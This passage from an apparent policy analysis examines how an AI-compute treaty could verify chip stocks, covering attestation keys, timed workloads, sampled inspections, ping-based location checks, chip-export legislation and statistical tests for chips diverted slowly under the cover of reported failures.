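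A key leak at the manufacturer would be far worse. Someone with a copy of every key made in a factory could impersonate any of its chips, and someone who could also add false entries to the manufacturer's records could register chips that never existed. These are the risks that most concern Cankaya in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". An American verifier would have little reason to believe a signature from a Huawei chip if China's government could order Huawei to hand over the keys, and China might distrust Nvidia's records for the same reason.

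Cankaya would not trust the electronics even after an inspection, unless the country relying on them had made and assembled them itself. Under a strict reading, this rules out almost every AI chip an American inspector would inspect, since Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. An experiment Cankaya cites gives the caution some basis. Researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon, without altering the layout, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

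### Timed workloads

A timed workload tests what the chip can do, so it still has some value if the key has leaked. The verifier sets a computation that the operator could not have prepared in advance and measures how long the answer takes. If the task requires 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, an H100 running at half its theoretical maximum would finish in about 60 seconds. An H20 would need about 200 seconds even at its theoretical maximum, so a 90-second deadline would separate the two and still allow for a somewhat slow H100.

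The test is much less sensitive to bias defects. If a whole rack shares one task and one of its 72 GPUs is missing, the other 71 take only 1.4% longer, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Giving each GPU its own task is better. Memory needs a separate test, which cannot replace the arithmetic test. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, so an H20 would pass a memory test designed for an H100.

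The main weakness of such a test is that a small computer in the rack could forward the task to the diverted chip in a covert facility and return the correct answer on time. The simplest defence is to disconnect the machine from everything except the verifier's equipment during the test. Another is to set questions that leave no time for forwarding. Cankaya describes a memory challenge in which the verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data and then requests random pieces of it. Local memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds, several times more than the expected timing noise on a well-tuned connection. The design is promising, but nobody seems to have demonstrated that it can tell one server's memory from another's. Remote location checks rely on delays over longer distances, which are easier to measure.

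Operators lose computing time to these tests. Filling the working memory of a group of linked servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives as well takes hours. A 30-minute test every 90 days would take up only 0.02% of a machine's time. The total loss may be larger, because pausing one server can stop a training job that runs on thousands, so operators would want to schedule tests between jobs. The verifier should let them postpone a test, perhaps by a few hours, but not for long enough to bring a diverted chip back.

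### Why Cankaya adds guards and network taps

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the monitored state has some of the best hackers in the world and its companies cooperate with it, so any one protection may fail without warning. Seals, hardware keys and fingerprints based on tiny manufacturing differences are therefore "not relied on as the only layer of defense". Cameras, sensors or guards monitor who enters the data center and which devices they touch, while inspectors check random samples of the equipment. The design also has to work with existing chips, many of which have no secure key.

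Much of the evidence comes from network taps, devices on the cables that record the traffic leaving a group of servers as hashes. These are short codes that reveal nothing about the data but change if anyone alters it. The verifier keeps the hashes and can later pick some at random. The operator must then supply the original data to a sealed-off computer on the site, which repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches. A dummy could not have done the calculation, so a rack that produced verified results must have had real computing power behind it.

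This is stronger evidence than a serial number, but it was designed to show what chips compute and can't always show whether they exist. An operator can claim that a rack of dummies is idle, because an idle rack also sends out very little data. To tell the two apart, the verifier would need to test the idle machines with memory challenges or timed workloads. If the operator claims that a data center is busy, it has to fake a record of work for any dummies there, which makes keeping them there riskier than keeping them in a warehouse.

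Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For eight H100s at 2025 prices, those limits are about $25,000 and $2,500. These are targets for a system that nobody has built yet, and they probably leave out much of the expense of guards and inspectors. The argument for combining protections doesn't depend on these targets, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to defeat every layer each time.

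### Chips shown at two sites

If inspectors visit two data centers on different days, the operator can truck the same servers from one to the other overnight. This works best when the servers are boxed and their stickers can be removed. Attestation would reveal that the same chips had been counted twice, as long as their keys were secret. If the chips have no key, or have one the verifier doesn't trust, inspectors have to schedule the visits too close together for the servers to be moved.

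The IAEA uses simultaneous inspections, visiting several plants at once or within a short period, so that a state cannot present the same material twice. Doing this for chips would take many inspectors. If a state has 100 data centers and each needs a team of four for three days, counting the chips at all of them at once would require 400 people for those three days.

A movement freeze needs fewer people but more time. Once the verifier announces a count, no chip may enter or leave any declared site until inspectors have finished at all of them. Chips already in racks keep running. Twenty teams could count the 100 data centers in 15 days, and 50 teams could do it in six. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already requires approval for transfers, so the verifier could withhold approval during the count. Deliveries and off-site repairs would have to wait. An emergency move during the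 count would warrant an immediate visit. Inspectors would still need cameras or seals at the sites they hadn't reached, to detect any chips moved in violation of the freeze.

Neither method catches chips that are brought back from a covert facility for the count, because every declared site would then have the right number of genuine chips, which would pass every test. Only short-notice inspections help. If inspectors arrive within two hours of giving notice and the covert facility is five hours away, the chips can't return in time. Even if they could, every recall would interrupt the covert training run.

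A workload test can also be simultaneous. If the verifier challenged every declared H100 in the same minute, each chip would have its own task and could not finish a second one before the deadline. For a state with a million chips, the test would take up about 17,000 chip-hours, plus the time to restart training jobs, and would require no transport or lodging. It would measure how much computing power the state could use at that moment, including any from a covert facility with a fast enough connection, so it can complement a physical count but cannot replace one.

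### Whether identities can be copied

A verifier can't assume that a chip's identity is impossible to copy. People can copy labels with ordinary office equipment, and nobody can guarantee that a state will never extract a key. But the verifier only needs a copied identity to fail some test the state can't avoid, which seems achievable for chips that are installed and switched on. A dummy that answers with a stolen key still has to complete a timed workload, and if the machine is cut off from outside help, it needs a real chip of about the right speed to do that. A state would gain little by diverting a declared chip if it had to install a similar one in its place.

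The premise is much weaker for chips in storage, because inspectors can check only labels, seals, weight and images, none of which reveals a chip that was already dead when they sealed the box. To find dead chips, inspectors can bring a test bench to the warehouse, pick boxes at random and run the hardware inside. If each server takes an hour, a team with four benches could test about 32 servers, or 256 chips, in an eight-hour day. Operators will object to having new hardware unpacked, and some of it may need cooling or power that a warehouse lacks. In that case, the verifier could require the operator to take the chosen servers to a data center under escort, and list them as unverified until they have run.

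## How many chips inspectors must check, and how chips can report their location

Even with a test that works on one chip, the verifier must still decide how many chips to test. Shavit assumes an inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, testing every chip in a state with a million could occupy 1,000 inspectors for a year, and the IAEA had only 280 active inspectors in 2021. Inspectors would therefore check a random sample large enough to catch a diversion that matters. Chips that are switched on can also answer signals that show roughly where they are.

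### Drawing a sample from the register

In the inspections Baker describes, the verifier randomly picks identifiers from the list of chips a site is supposed to hold. The operator gives access to those chips, and inspectors check that each one is there. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors would also read each chip's log of recent training and look for signs of tampering. Operators who don't want inspectors in their data centers could send the chosen chips to a neutral site instead. That might work for reading logs, but it is a poor way to detect diversion because the state has time to fetch a chip from a covert facility.

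Suppose a state has N chips, of which d are missing or have dummies in their place, and inspectors check n chips at random. Each missing chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. If the verifier accepts a chance β of missing them all, it needs a sample of:

*n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))*

Nuclear inspectors use the same approximation, which slightly overstates the number of checks. For a detection probability of 95%, β is 0.05. With a million chips, the results are:

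| Missing chips | Chips to check | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 129 | 23,000 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 29,500 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 259,000 | 26% |

Except for very small losses, the number of checks needed is close to 3N/d, where N is the number of chips in the stock and d is the number missing. Halving the loss therefore doubles the number of checks. A larger stock also requires more checks if the number of missing chips stays the same. Finding a loss of 129 among ten million chips would take about 230,000 checks. But if 1% of the chips are missing, about 300 checks are enough whether the state owns 100,000 chips or ten million. Baker similarly recommends sampling provided that compliant chips do not vastly outnumber the others, a condition poorly met by a state that diverts only 129 of its million chips.

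Still, the workload looks manageable. Checking 23,000 chips every 90 days comes to about 93,000 checks a year, or 93 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector a year. Shavit's own estimate covers a hypothetical world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end would take around 232,000 checks a year and 232 inspectors. For the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same method would need about ten times as many inspectors, or eight times the IAEA's inspectorate.

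Suppose a government takes 13 chips from each of ten companies that own 100,000 chips each. If inspectors check 2.3% of the chips at one company, they have a 26% chance of finding that any are missing. Checking 2.3% at all ten raises the chance to 95%. Shavit therefore suggests monitoring every owner in the background, as if all their chips were a single stock.

### Imperfect tests and repeated visits

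The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing chip or a dummy when they reach it. If they recognise it only with probability q, the sample has to grow:

*n ≈ (N ÷ q)(1 − β^(1/d))*

To detect the presence of 129 dummies with a test that catches only half of those it checks, inspectors need to check 46,000 chips, instead of 23,000 with a perfect test. If the test catches one in ten, they need to check 230,000. When few chips are missing, even testing every chip may not be enough. With ten dummies among a million chips and a test that catches each dummy with 25% probability, testing all million gives only a 94% chance of finding at least one.

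This correction holds only if the test fails at random. If inspectors only read labels, q is zero for a well-labelled dummy, and a larger sample does not help. Combining a quick test on many chips with a demanding test on fewer makes sense. For example, inspectors might check that all 23,000 chips in a sample are present and run a timed workload on 3,000 of them. They would have a 95% chance of detecting 129 empty slots but only a 32% chance of detecting 129 well-labelled dummies. A state that knew these numbers would use dummies, so the demanding test should cover as much of the sample as the budget allows.

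Repeated visits raise the chance of detection, provided inspectors draw a new sample each time and the diverted chips are not returned. If inspectors check about 5,800 chips a quarter, the chance that they will have detected 129 missing chips is 53% after the first visit, 78% after the second, 89% after the third and 95% after the fourth. The four visits together check about as many chips as one inspection of 23,000. But 129 chips can reach the draft treaty's training limit in 90 days, so the state could have completed four forbidden training runs by the fourth visit.

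A state could instead divert fewer chips and run them for longer. Thirty-two chips would take a year to reach the limit. If inspectors check 23,000 chips every quarter, they have a 52% chance of noticing the diversion at the first visit and a 95% chance over four visits. The state gains almost no secrecy, because it has a quarter as many chips to hide but must hide them through four times as many inspections. Shavit reaches a similar result and puts the cheat's gain from a longer run at less than 5%. The comparison slightly favors the inspectors, because the last of the four visits comes just as the run is finishing.

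### Chips that escape the sample

The easiest way for a state to keep diverted chips out of the sample is to call them unavailable. Suppose that 10,000 of a state's million chips are in transit or under repair at any time, and that the state lists all 129 diverted chips among them. If inspectors replace each unavailable chip in their sample with an available one, they will never discover that the diverted chips are missing, however many chips they check. They should refuse substitutes and either follow the chosen chip to the repair depot or wait for it at its destination.

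Baker's system would limit time in transit and also require data centers and warehouses to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Otherwise an operator could claim to have just sent away the chip that inspectors want to see. Baker compares this to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which an operator files records that it cannot later change, before knowing whether inspectors will come. The draft treaty's 14 days' notice of transfers could serve the same purpose, because any move not already on file when inspectors ask for a chip would be a violation.

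Telling the operator in advance which chips will be checked weakens an inspection more than telling it when inspectors will arrive. A 2.3% sample would include, on average, three of the 129 diverted chips. If the operator gets the list of identifiers a day early, it can bring back those three and keep using the other 126 at the covert site. If it knows only that inspectors are coming, it has to bring back all 129. Inspectors should therefore wait until they are at the racks to announce which chips they have chosen, one hall at a time.

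According to Baker, the IAEA traditionally gave 24 hours' notice of inspections, but states that accept the Additional Protocol agree to two hours or, in exceptional circumstances, less. A truck averaging 80 kilometres an hour could bring chips back from about 1,900 kilometres away in 24 hours but from only 160 kilometres away in two, which is still enough time to return them from a nearby town.

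During the visit, Baker would have inspectors watch the exits of rooms they have not yet checked and examine whatever leaves the building, so that the operator can't move hidden chips around ahead of them. Cameras at the doors would cover the weeks between visits. A state that diverted sixteen eight-chip servers would have to get about two tonnes of equipment past the cameras. Removing single chips would be less conspicuous, so inspectors would still need to check a sample of the chips.

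The sampling formula also assumes that inspectors choose chips independently of one another, but they would rather check whole racks, which is less work. A million chips fill about 13,900 racks of 72, so inspectors could check 23,000 chips by visiting 319 racks. If the state had taken one chip from each of 129 racks, they would have a 95% chance of finding a gap. If it had instead replaced two whole racks with dummies, their chance would be under 5%, even though more chips would be missing. Choosing 23,000 chips individually would raise that chance to 96%, but inspectors would have to visit about 11,300 racks.

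A better compromise is to test one randomly chosen chip in every rack. With a reliable test, those 13,900 checks would catch any rack made up entirely of dummies. If 129 chips were missing, each from a different rack, the checks would have an 84% chance of detecting at least one of them. Inspectors also need to sample every site, or at least be able to query its chips remotely. If they visit ten of a country's hundred data centers and all the missing chips come from one, they have at best a 10% chance of visiting that one.

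### What a signal's delay can show

Remote location checks rely on the speed of light. A server in a known place, called a landmark server, asks a chip for attestation and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the trip goes both ways:

*greatest possible distance = 150 km × delay in milliseconds*

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there. With several landmark servers, each reply limits the chip to a circle, and it must be where the circles overlap. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and seldom follow a straight line, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

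A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or may be nearby on a congested network. Someone hiding a chip can always add delay but cannot remove the delay that distance causes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that the delay method is much less precise than GPS but harder to spoof. Ansari cites the institute's estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

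That precision is good enough to show that a chip has crossed an ocean, but a treaty verifier also needs to detect shorter moves. A covert facility 20 kilometres from the declared data center adds about 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip in fibre, which ordinary network delays can easily hide. A landmark server inside the data center would give a tighter limit on the chip's distance, but the time the chip takes to compute its signature adds to the measured round trip. If signing takes a millisecond, the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 150 kilometres.

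Chips can't respond to a location check if they have no power or if their owners keep the data center off the internet for security. A missing response is therefore not evidence of diversion, but inspectors can use it to decide which chips to check. Suppose 990,000 of a state's million chips respond from the right place and 10,000 don't respond. If all 129 diverted chips are among those 10,000, inspectors need to check only 230 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, compared with 23,000 if they sample from the whole stock. This hundredfold reduction is probably the best argument for including remote checks in a treaty, but it depends on inspectors being able to trust the responses.

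### Location checks for export control

Nearly all the practical work on location verification aims to stop smuggling. In 2026, three researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, published the most thorough comparison of methods. They considered inspector visits, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, explains the comparison to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

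Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks, which the researchers call ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The other methods weren't secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise acknowledges that pings have serious limitations and recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

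Chips detected per dollar is a sensible measure for an export-control agency because, as Feldgoise says, such an agency cannot expect to prevent all smuggling and mainly wants to disrupt large rings. It is less suitable for a treaty, because a method that cheaply finds thousands of smuggled chips could still miss the 129 that a government has hidden most carefully.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location verification for exported advanced AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). In November it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled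 support for adding a group of bills on chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) does not list them, so it is unclear whether the Chip Security Act is included. The Act had not become law by that date.

The Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits as an alternative to pings. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" and counts "periodic on-site audits" as one. Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could meet it by requiring unannounced visits. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill,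 defends the audit option as a way to cover data centers with no outside connection. Those sites do need some form of visit, because pings cannot reach them.

Industry has disagreed about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* supports Foster's account, reporting that someone has already built a rudimentary version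 of the technology for the H100 and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, so the requirement does not cover every foreign cloud company. Nvidia describes the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The company will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that products are where they should be. The software estimates location partly from communication delays and partly from data the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia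 Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

The requirement is a step forward because a large manufacturer is making location checks a condition for some of its customers, but its reach is still small. Megaspeed alone had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, more than the lower bound Nvidia gives for the software's entire coverage a year later. Nvidia had earlier declined to say whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Whether it can will depend partly on what happens when a customer's chips stop reporting, since a smuggler can leave chips switched off until they arrive and then never connect them.

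### When the state owns the network

Location checks raise a smuggler's costs even if a skilled opponent could defeat them. A trader who resells thousands of servers makes less profit if an expert has to modify each one, and investigators gain a lead if chips in a Malaysian warehouse stop reporting their location without explanation. But a government that breaks a treaty may need only 129 chips, and it can have its best engineers work on them for months.

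The most obvious way to defeat the location check is to steal the chip's secret key. Shavit writes that hardware-security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation and its protected firmware, the built-in software that controls it. A small computer in the declared data center could then answer with the stolen key and pass the check while the real chip works elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, regard this as a weakness of current ping-based methods and propose identifying each GPU by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and these hardware fingerprints would need to be much harder to imitate than to measure.

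Chips already in use would need a firmware update before they could answer location checks automatically, and a state might also evade the checks by installing an older version that lacks this feature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against installing older firmware is probably not secure enough and that a treaty might need new chips. Ansari similarly considers software-based location checks feasible in the near term but says strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

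A state that controls its network can slow every signal in the country, but it cannot make a distant chip answer quickly without a copy of the key. It can, however, make chips that were never diverted look as suspicious as those that were. If 300,000 chips respond slowly or not at all during an alleged cable fault, the verifier can no longer narrow its investigation to a short list of 10,000. The treaty should therefore count a long outage as a reason for visits, whatever its cause.

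The state could also interfere with the landmark servers. If it can secretly move a server or alter its clock, it can falsify every distance that server measures. Placing the servers abroad would protect them, but in a country as large as China or the United States, their measurements might show only that a chip is somewhere in the country, not whether it is in its declared data center. The verifier would therefore have to put its own sealed servers in or near the declared data centers and inspect them as carefully as the chips. This would require much of the access that remote checks were meant to avoid.

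A treaty verifier has the right to enter the building and open the rack, which an export-control agency usually lacks abroad. A small computer that signs with a stolen key looks nothing like an H100, and inspectors who ask for the key's original chip by serial number will find an empty slot or a dummy. Shavit adds that most attacks on a chip's hardware leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. The verifier should therefore keep sampling chips that respond correctly as well as those that don't respond. If it distrusts the responses entirely, it must return to making 23,000 checks every 90 days.

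## Small losses spread over years

If a state removes 129 chips in one night, the next inspection can find all 129 missing. If it instead removes two or three a week and reports each one as a failure, it reaches the same total within a year without any week looking unusual. Inspectors who assess each visit separately may keep finding small discrepancies and accepting them.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion

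Nuclear inspectors plan separately for fast and slow losses. The IAEA defines abrupt diversion as removing a significant quantity in a single action, or a smaller amount if that is a large fraction of the declared stock. Protracted diversion is a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, usually about a year. The quantity part of the agency's inspection goal for a plant covers the loss of a significant quantity over that period, however slowly it happens, while the timeliness part covers only abrupt diversion.

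Avenhaus (1984), a specialist in safeguards statistics, defined these aims as a high probability of detection and a short expected time until detection. The two conflict because inspectors who wait for more data can detect slow losses more reliably but discover sudden ones too late.

Near-real-time accountancy, in which a plant balances its material accounts every week or so, is meant to achieve both. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) applied six statistical tests to a model reprocessing plant that handles about 10,000 kg of plutonium a year and takes stock every five working days. The standard deviation of material unaccounted for (MUF) was 4 kg for one period, so inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 13 kg within it. Over 60 periods the standard deviation grew to 154 kg, and an evenly spread loss had to reach about 500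 kg to be as easy to detect. Most of that growth came from systematic errors, which repeat in every balance. If the plant had recalibrated its instruments after each period, the standard deviation would have been about 21 kg.

More frequent balances do not help against a patient thief. Avenhaus and another statistician, Jaech, showed in 1981 that if inspectors do not know how a thief will spread the loss, a single balance over the whole period gives the best guaranteed chance of detecting it. The thief will choose the pattern that is hardest to detect, and any test that gives extra weight to particular weeks leaves other weeks less protected. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), the manual for an American accounting tool, gives the example of a goal to detect a loss within three months. Monthly balances would not raise the best achievable chance of detecting a slow loss over that time, though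 they could reveal a sudden one sooner.

### Tests that add up the losses

The simplest way to watch for slow losses is to keep a running total, called cumulative MUF:

*cumulative MUF after n periods = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFₙ*

Inspectors compare the total with an alarm level after each period. According to Shoman, this works well for slow losses that begin early in the record and less well for those that begin late, when the total has already accumulated a lot of error.

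Page's test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, also adds up the results but discards old evidence that points to no loss:

*new score = old score + latest result − k, or zero if that is negative*

The test gives an alarm when the score exceeds a level h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up in the score. Bourazas (2026) writes in *Statistical Process Control* that the best value of k is half the change one wants to detect, and that a higher h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Markin and Shipley of Los Alamos compared Page's test with other tests of this type in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (1982). All of these tests can give an alarm after any new result, so on average they detect a loss sooner than a test of fixed length.

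Consecutive balances share a measurement, because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. An error in that measurement makes one balance too low and the next too high. Statisticians can correct for this by predicting each balance from the earlier ones and testing only the difference between the predicted and actual values. The table shows how often two of the tests in the model plant raised an alarm within 60 periods, with a total false alarm probability of 5%.

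| Plutonium lost | Cumulative MUF | Page's test on corrected results |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, evenly over all 60 periods | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 500 kg, evenly over all 60 periods | 90% | 26% |
| 50 kg, evenly over the first 40 periods | 12% | Over 99% |
| 50 kg, in two blocks of six periods | 6–9% | Over 99% |

The first and third rows differ only in that the thief stops in the third. The correction subtracts a steady theft as if it were the error of a badly calibrated instrument. The test responds when the theft ends and the results change, so in the third case it gave little sign of the loss until then.

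Avenhaus and colleagues concluded that no test was best against every pattern of loss, and suggested combining one based on the running total with one based on corrected results. They warned against running all six tests at once because that would produce too many false alarms. They also assumed that the operator does not falsify the data, which a verifier cannot assume about a state that reports its own broken chips.

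### Excess failures among a million chips

Inspectors can count the chips they can see, so they need these tests only for chips that a state reports as failed but does not present for inspection. Inspectors then have to judge whether the number of reported failures is plausible.

No published study has measured how often AI chips fail permanently, so the rate of 5% a year used here is an assumption. At that rate, a state that keeps a million chips running would expect 50,000 failures a year. If chips fail independently, the standard deviation is about the square root of 50,000, or 224. An honest state would have more than 50,700 failures in fewer than one year in a thousand, so an excess of 700 would stand out. If chips instead always failed eight at a time, perhaps because a power fault destroyed a whole server, the standard deviation would be 632 and the same excess would be unremarkable.

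All this requires the verifier to know the true failure rate. If it knows the rate only to within 10%, an honest state might have anywhere from 45,000 to 55,000 failures, so 5,000 failures above the expected 50,000 would not prove diversion. A forbidden run needs only 129 chips, nearly 40 times fewer than that excess.

Page's test has the same weakness. To detect a diversion of 1,000 chips a year, or 83 a month, the verifier might set k at 42 and h at 190. If the failures in five successive months differed from the expected 4,167 by +100, −60, +130, +90 and +110, the score would be 58, 0, 88, 136 and 204, and the alarm would go off in the fifth month. With these settings, an honest state would set off a false alarm about once in 20 years, and a diversion would set off the alarm after about five months on average. But if the true failure rate is 5.1% instead of 5%, an honest state also reports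 1,000 extra failures a year and sets off the alarm just as quickly.

Chance matters less relative to total losses as the period gets longer. Random variation in the total grows only with the square root of time, because months with high and low losses partly cancel out. An error in the assumed loss rate doesn't shrink in this way, because it adds the same amount every year.

| Years | Expected failures | Random variation (one standard deviation) | Error if the assumed rate is 10% off | Chips diverted at 1,000 a year |
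|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 224 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 250,000 | 500 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

After 20 years the diverted chips amount to 20 standard deviations of the random variation in failures, compared with about four and a half after the first year, but they are still only a fifth of the possible error from misjudging the failure rate. This matters because Scher and colleagues think a halt to dangerous AI development might last decades. To notice 1,000 diverted chips a year, the verifier must know the failure rate to better than one part in 50. To notice 129 a year, it must know the rate to about one part in 400.

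The verifier can't estimate the normal failure rate that accurately from the state's own history. If the diversion began before the records did, the false failures are already included in the apparent normal rate. A state that starts later can avoid a visible jump by increasing the number of false failures gradually and blaming the rise on the age of its chips.

### Comparing failure rates

The failure rate among other owners of the same chip model is a better standard. If the rest of the world runs four million of these chips and reports 200,000 failures a year, the verifier can expect 50,000 from a state with a million. Allowing for random variation in both groups, the standard deviation is 250, so an excess of 1,000 failures would be four standard deviations above the expected number.

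Failure rates can also differ between countries without any diversion. Chips in a hot, overworked data center may fail more often than others, and one operator may scrap a chip that another would restart. A 2% difference in failure rates from such causes would look the same as a diversion of 1,000 chips. The verifier would have to compare chips of similar age, workload and cooling, using the same definition of failure. Even then, the comparison would miss diversion if all the countries were cheating at similar rates. It would also be impossible for a chip that only one country uses, as may be the case with some Huawei models.

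Comparing sites within a country works well if the state takes all its chips from one place. In a country with 100 data centers of 10,000 chips each, where 500 chips are expected to fail at each site every year, a site that reports 1,500 failures is easy to spot. If the state instead adds ten false failures at every site, each reports about 510, and the increase is well within the standard deviation of 22. Testing the sites one by one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm across all 100, would detect this about 20% of the time. A single test on the national total would detect it more than 99% of the time if the verifier knew the true failure rate.

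Avenhaus and Jaech found the same for nuclear plants, where dividing a plant into smaller areas can make it harder to detect a loss spread across them. Norman and Baute (2021) describe a related problem in *Detecting Nuclear Material Diversion At The State-level*. The IAEA evaluates material unaccounted for (MUF) separately for each accounting area, although a state's obligations apply to the country as a whole. A chip verifier should therefore test the national total as well as look for unusual sites. It should also compare operators, since a government may find it easier to recruit one company than all of them.

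### Repair records and dead chips

Manufacturers' repair data can improve the estimate of the failure rate. A manufacturer receives faulty chips from many customers and tests them, so it can separate permanent failures from faults that a restart would have fixed. It can also confirm which chips a state returned. But manufacturers see only the chips that customers send back, which may be mostly those under warranty. A state's own chipmaker may also alter its records if the government asks.

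Recovering the dead chips is much more effective, because inspectors no longer need to know the failure rate. Suppose a state reports 51,000 failures, of which 1,000 are false, and cannot produce a dead chip for any of the false ones. If inspectors pick reports at random and ask for the chips, 153 requests give them a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 129 reports are false, they need about 1,150 requests for the same chance. The draft treaty's disposal rule already gives inspectors the right to ask. They would still have to confirm each chip's identity, in case the state offers a different dead chip.

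Some genuine failures, such as chips destroyed in a fire, will still leave nothing that inspectors can identify. If these are 1% of all failures, the verifier has to make a statistical judgment about 500 chips a year instead of 50,000. The standard deviation falls to 22 chips, and a 10% error in the estimated rate changes the expected number by 50, so an excess of 129 would stand out. The verifier should also carry every unexplained loss forward, with its serial number. If it instead wrote off up to 30 missing chips each quarter, a state could take 120 a year without exceeding the limit.

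### What slow diversion costs the cheat

A state that diverts chips slowly ends up with many old ones. If a chip's value relative to new hardware halves every two years, a chip is worth about 71% of a current one after a year, 50% after two and 18% after five. For a state that steadily removes 1,000 chips a year, each new at the time, the total after five years is:

*1,000 × (2 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−5/2)) ≈ 2,400 current chips*

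The state has taken 5,000 chips and lost more than half their value by waiting. Continuing longer would gain it little, because the old chips lose value almost as fast as new ones add it. At 1,000 a year, its secret stock would never be worth more than about 2,900 current chips. It would do even worse by taking chips that are already a few years old, which are the easiest to report as failed.

The two-year halving is an assumption, and a treaty might change it. If an agreement slows the development of better chips, diverted ones keep more of their value:

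| Time for a chip's relative value to halve | Value of 5,000 chips taken over five years |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 2,400 current chips |
| 4 years | 3,300 |
| 10 years | 4,200 |
| Never, because chip progress has stopped | 5,000 |

A complete freeze on chip progress would therefore remove the penalty and roughly double what the cheating state gains from the same removals. The diverted chips would still break down, and at a failure rate of 5% a year, about 4,400 of the 5,000 would be working at the end. The state could not openly send the failed ones for repair.

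The loss of value matters most to a state that wants to compete with rivals who have new hardware. It does little to protect a fixed training limit, because old chips do not slow down. A state that diverted 1,000 H100s a year and put each to work immediately would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three months, assuming no efficiency was lost in linking them. At ten chips a year, it would take about two and a half years.

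Every removal also brings another chance of exposure. A camera may record it, a guard may search the van, or someone involved may talk. If each of m removals has the same independent chance p of exposing the scheme, the total risk is:

*1 − (1 − p)^m*

Moving 5,000 chips over five years in weekly loads of about 20 takes 260 trips. If each trip carries a 1% risk of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once is 93%. Monthly loads of about 83 reduce that to 45% if the risk per trip stays the same, but larger loads are harder to hide. Nobody knows the actual risk per trip, and the trips would not be independent. A method that has worked 50 times will probably work again, so this calculation may overstate the risk to a competent team. But people who know about the scheme can reveal it at any time, including between trips.

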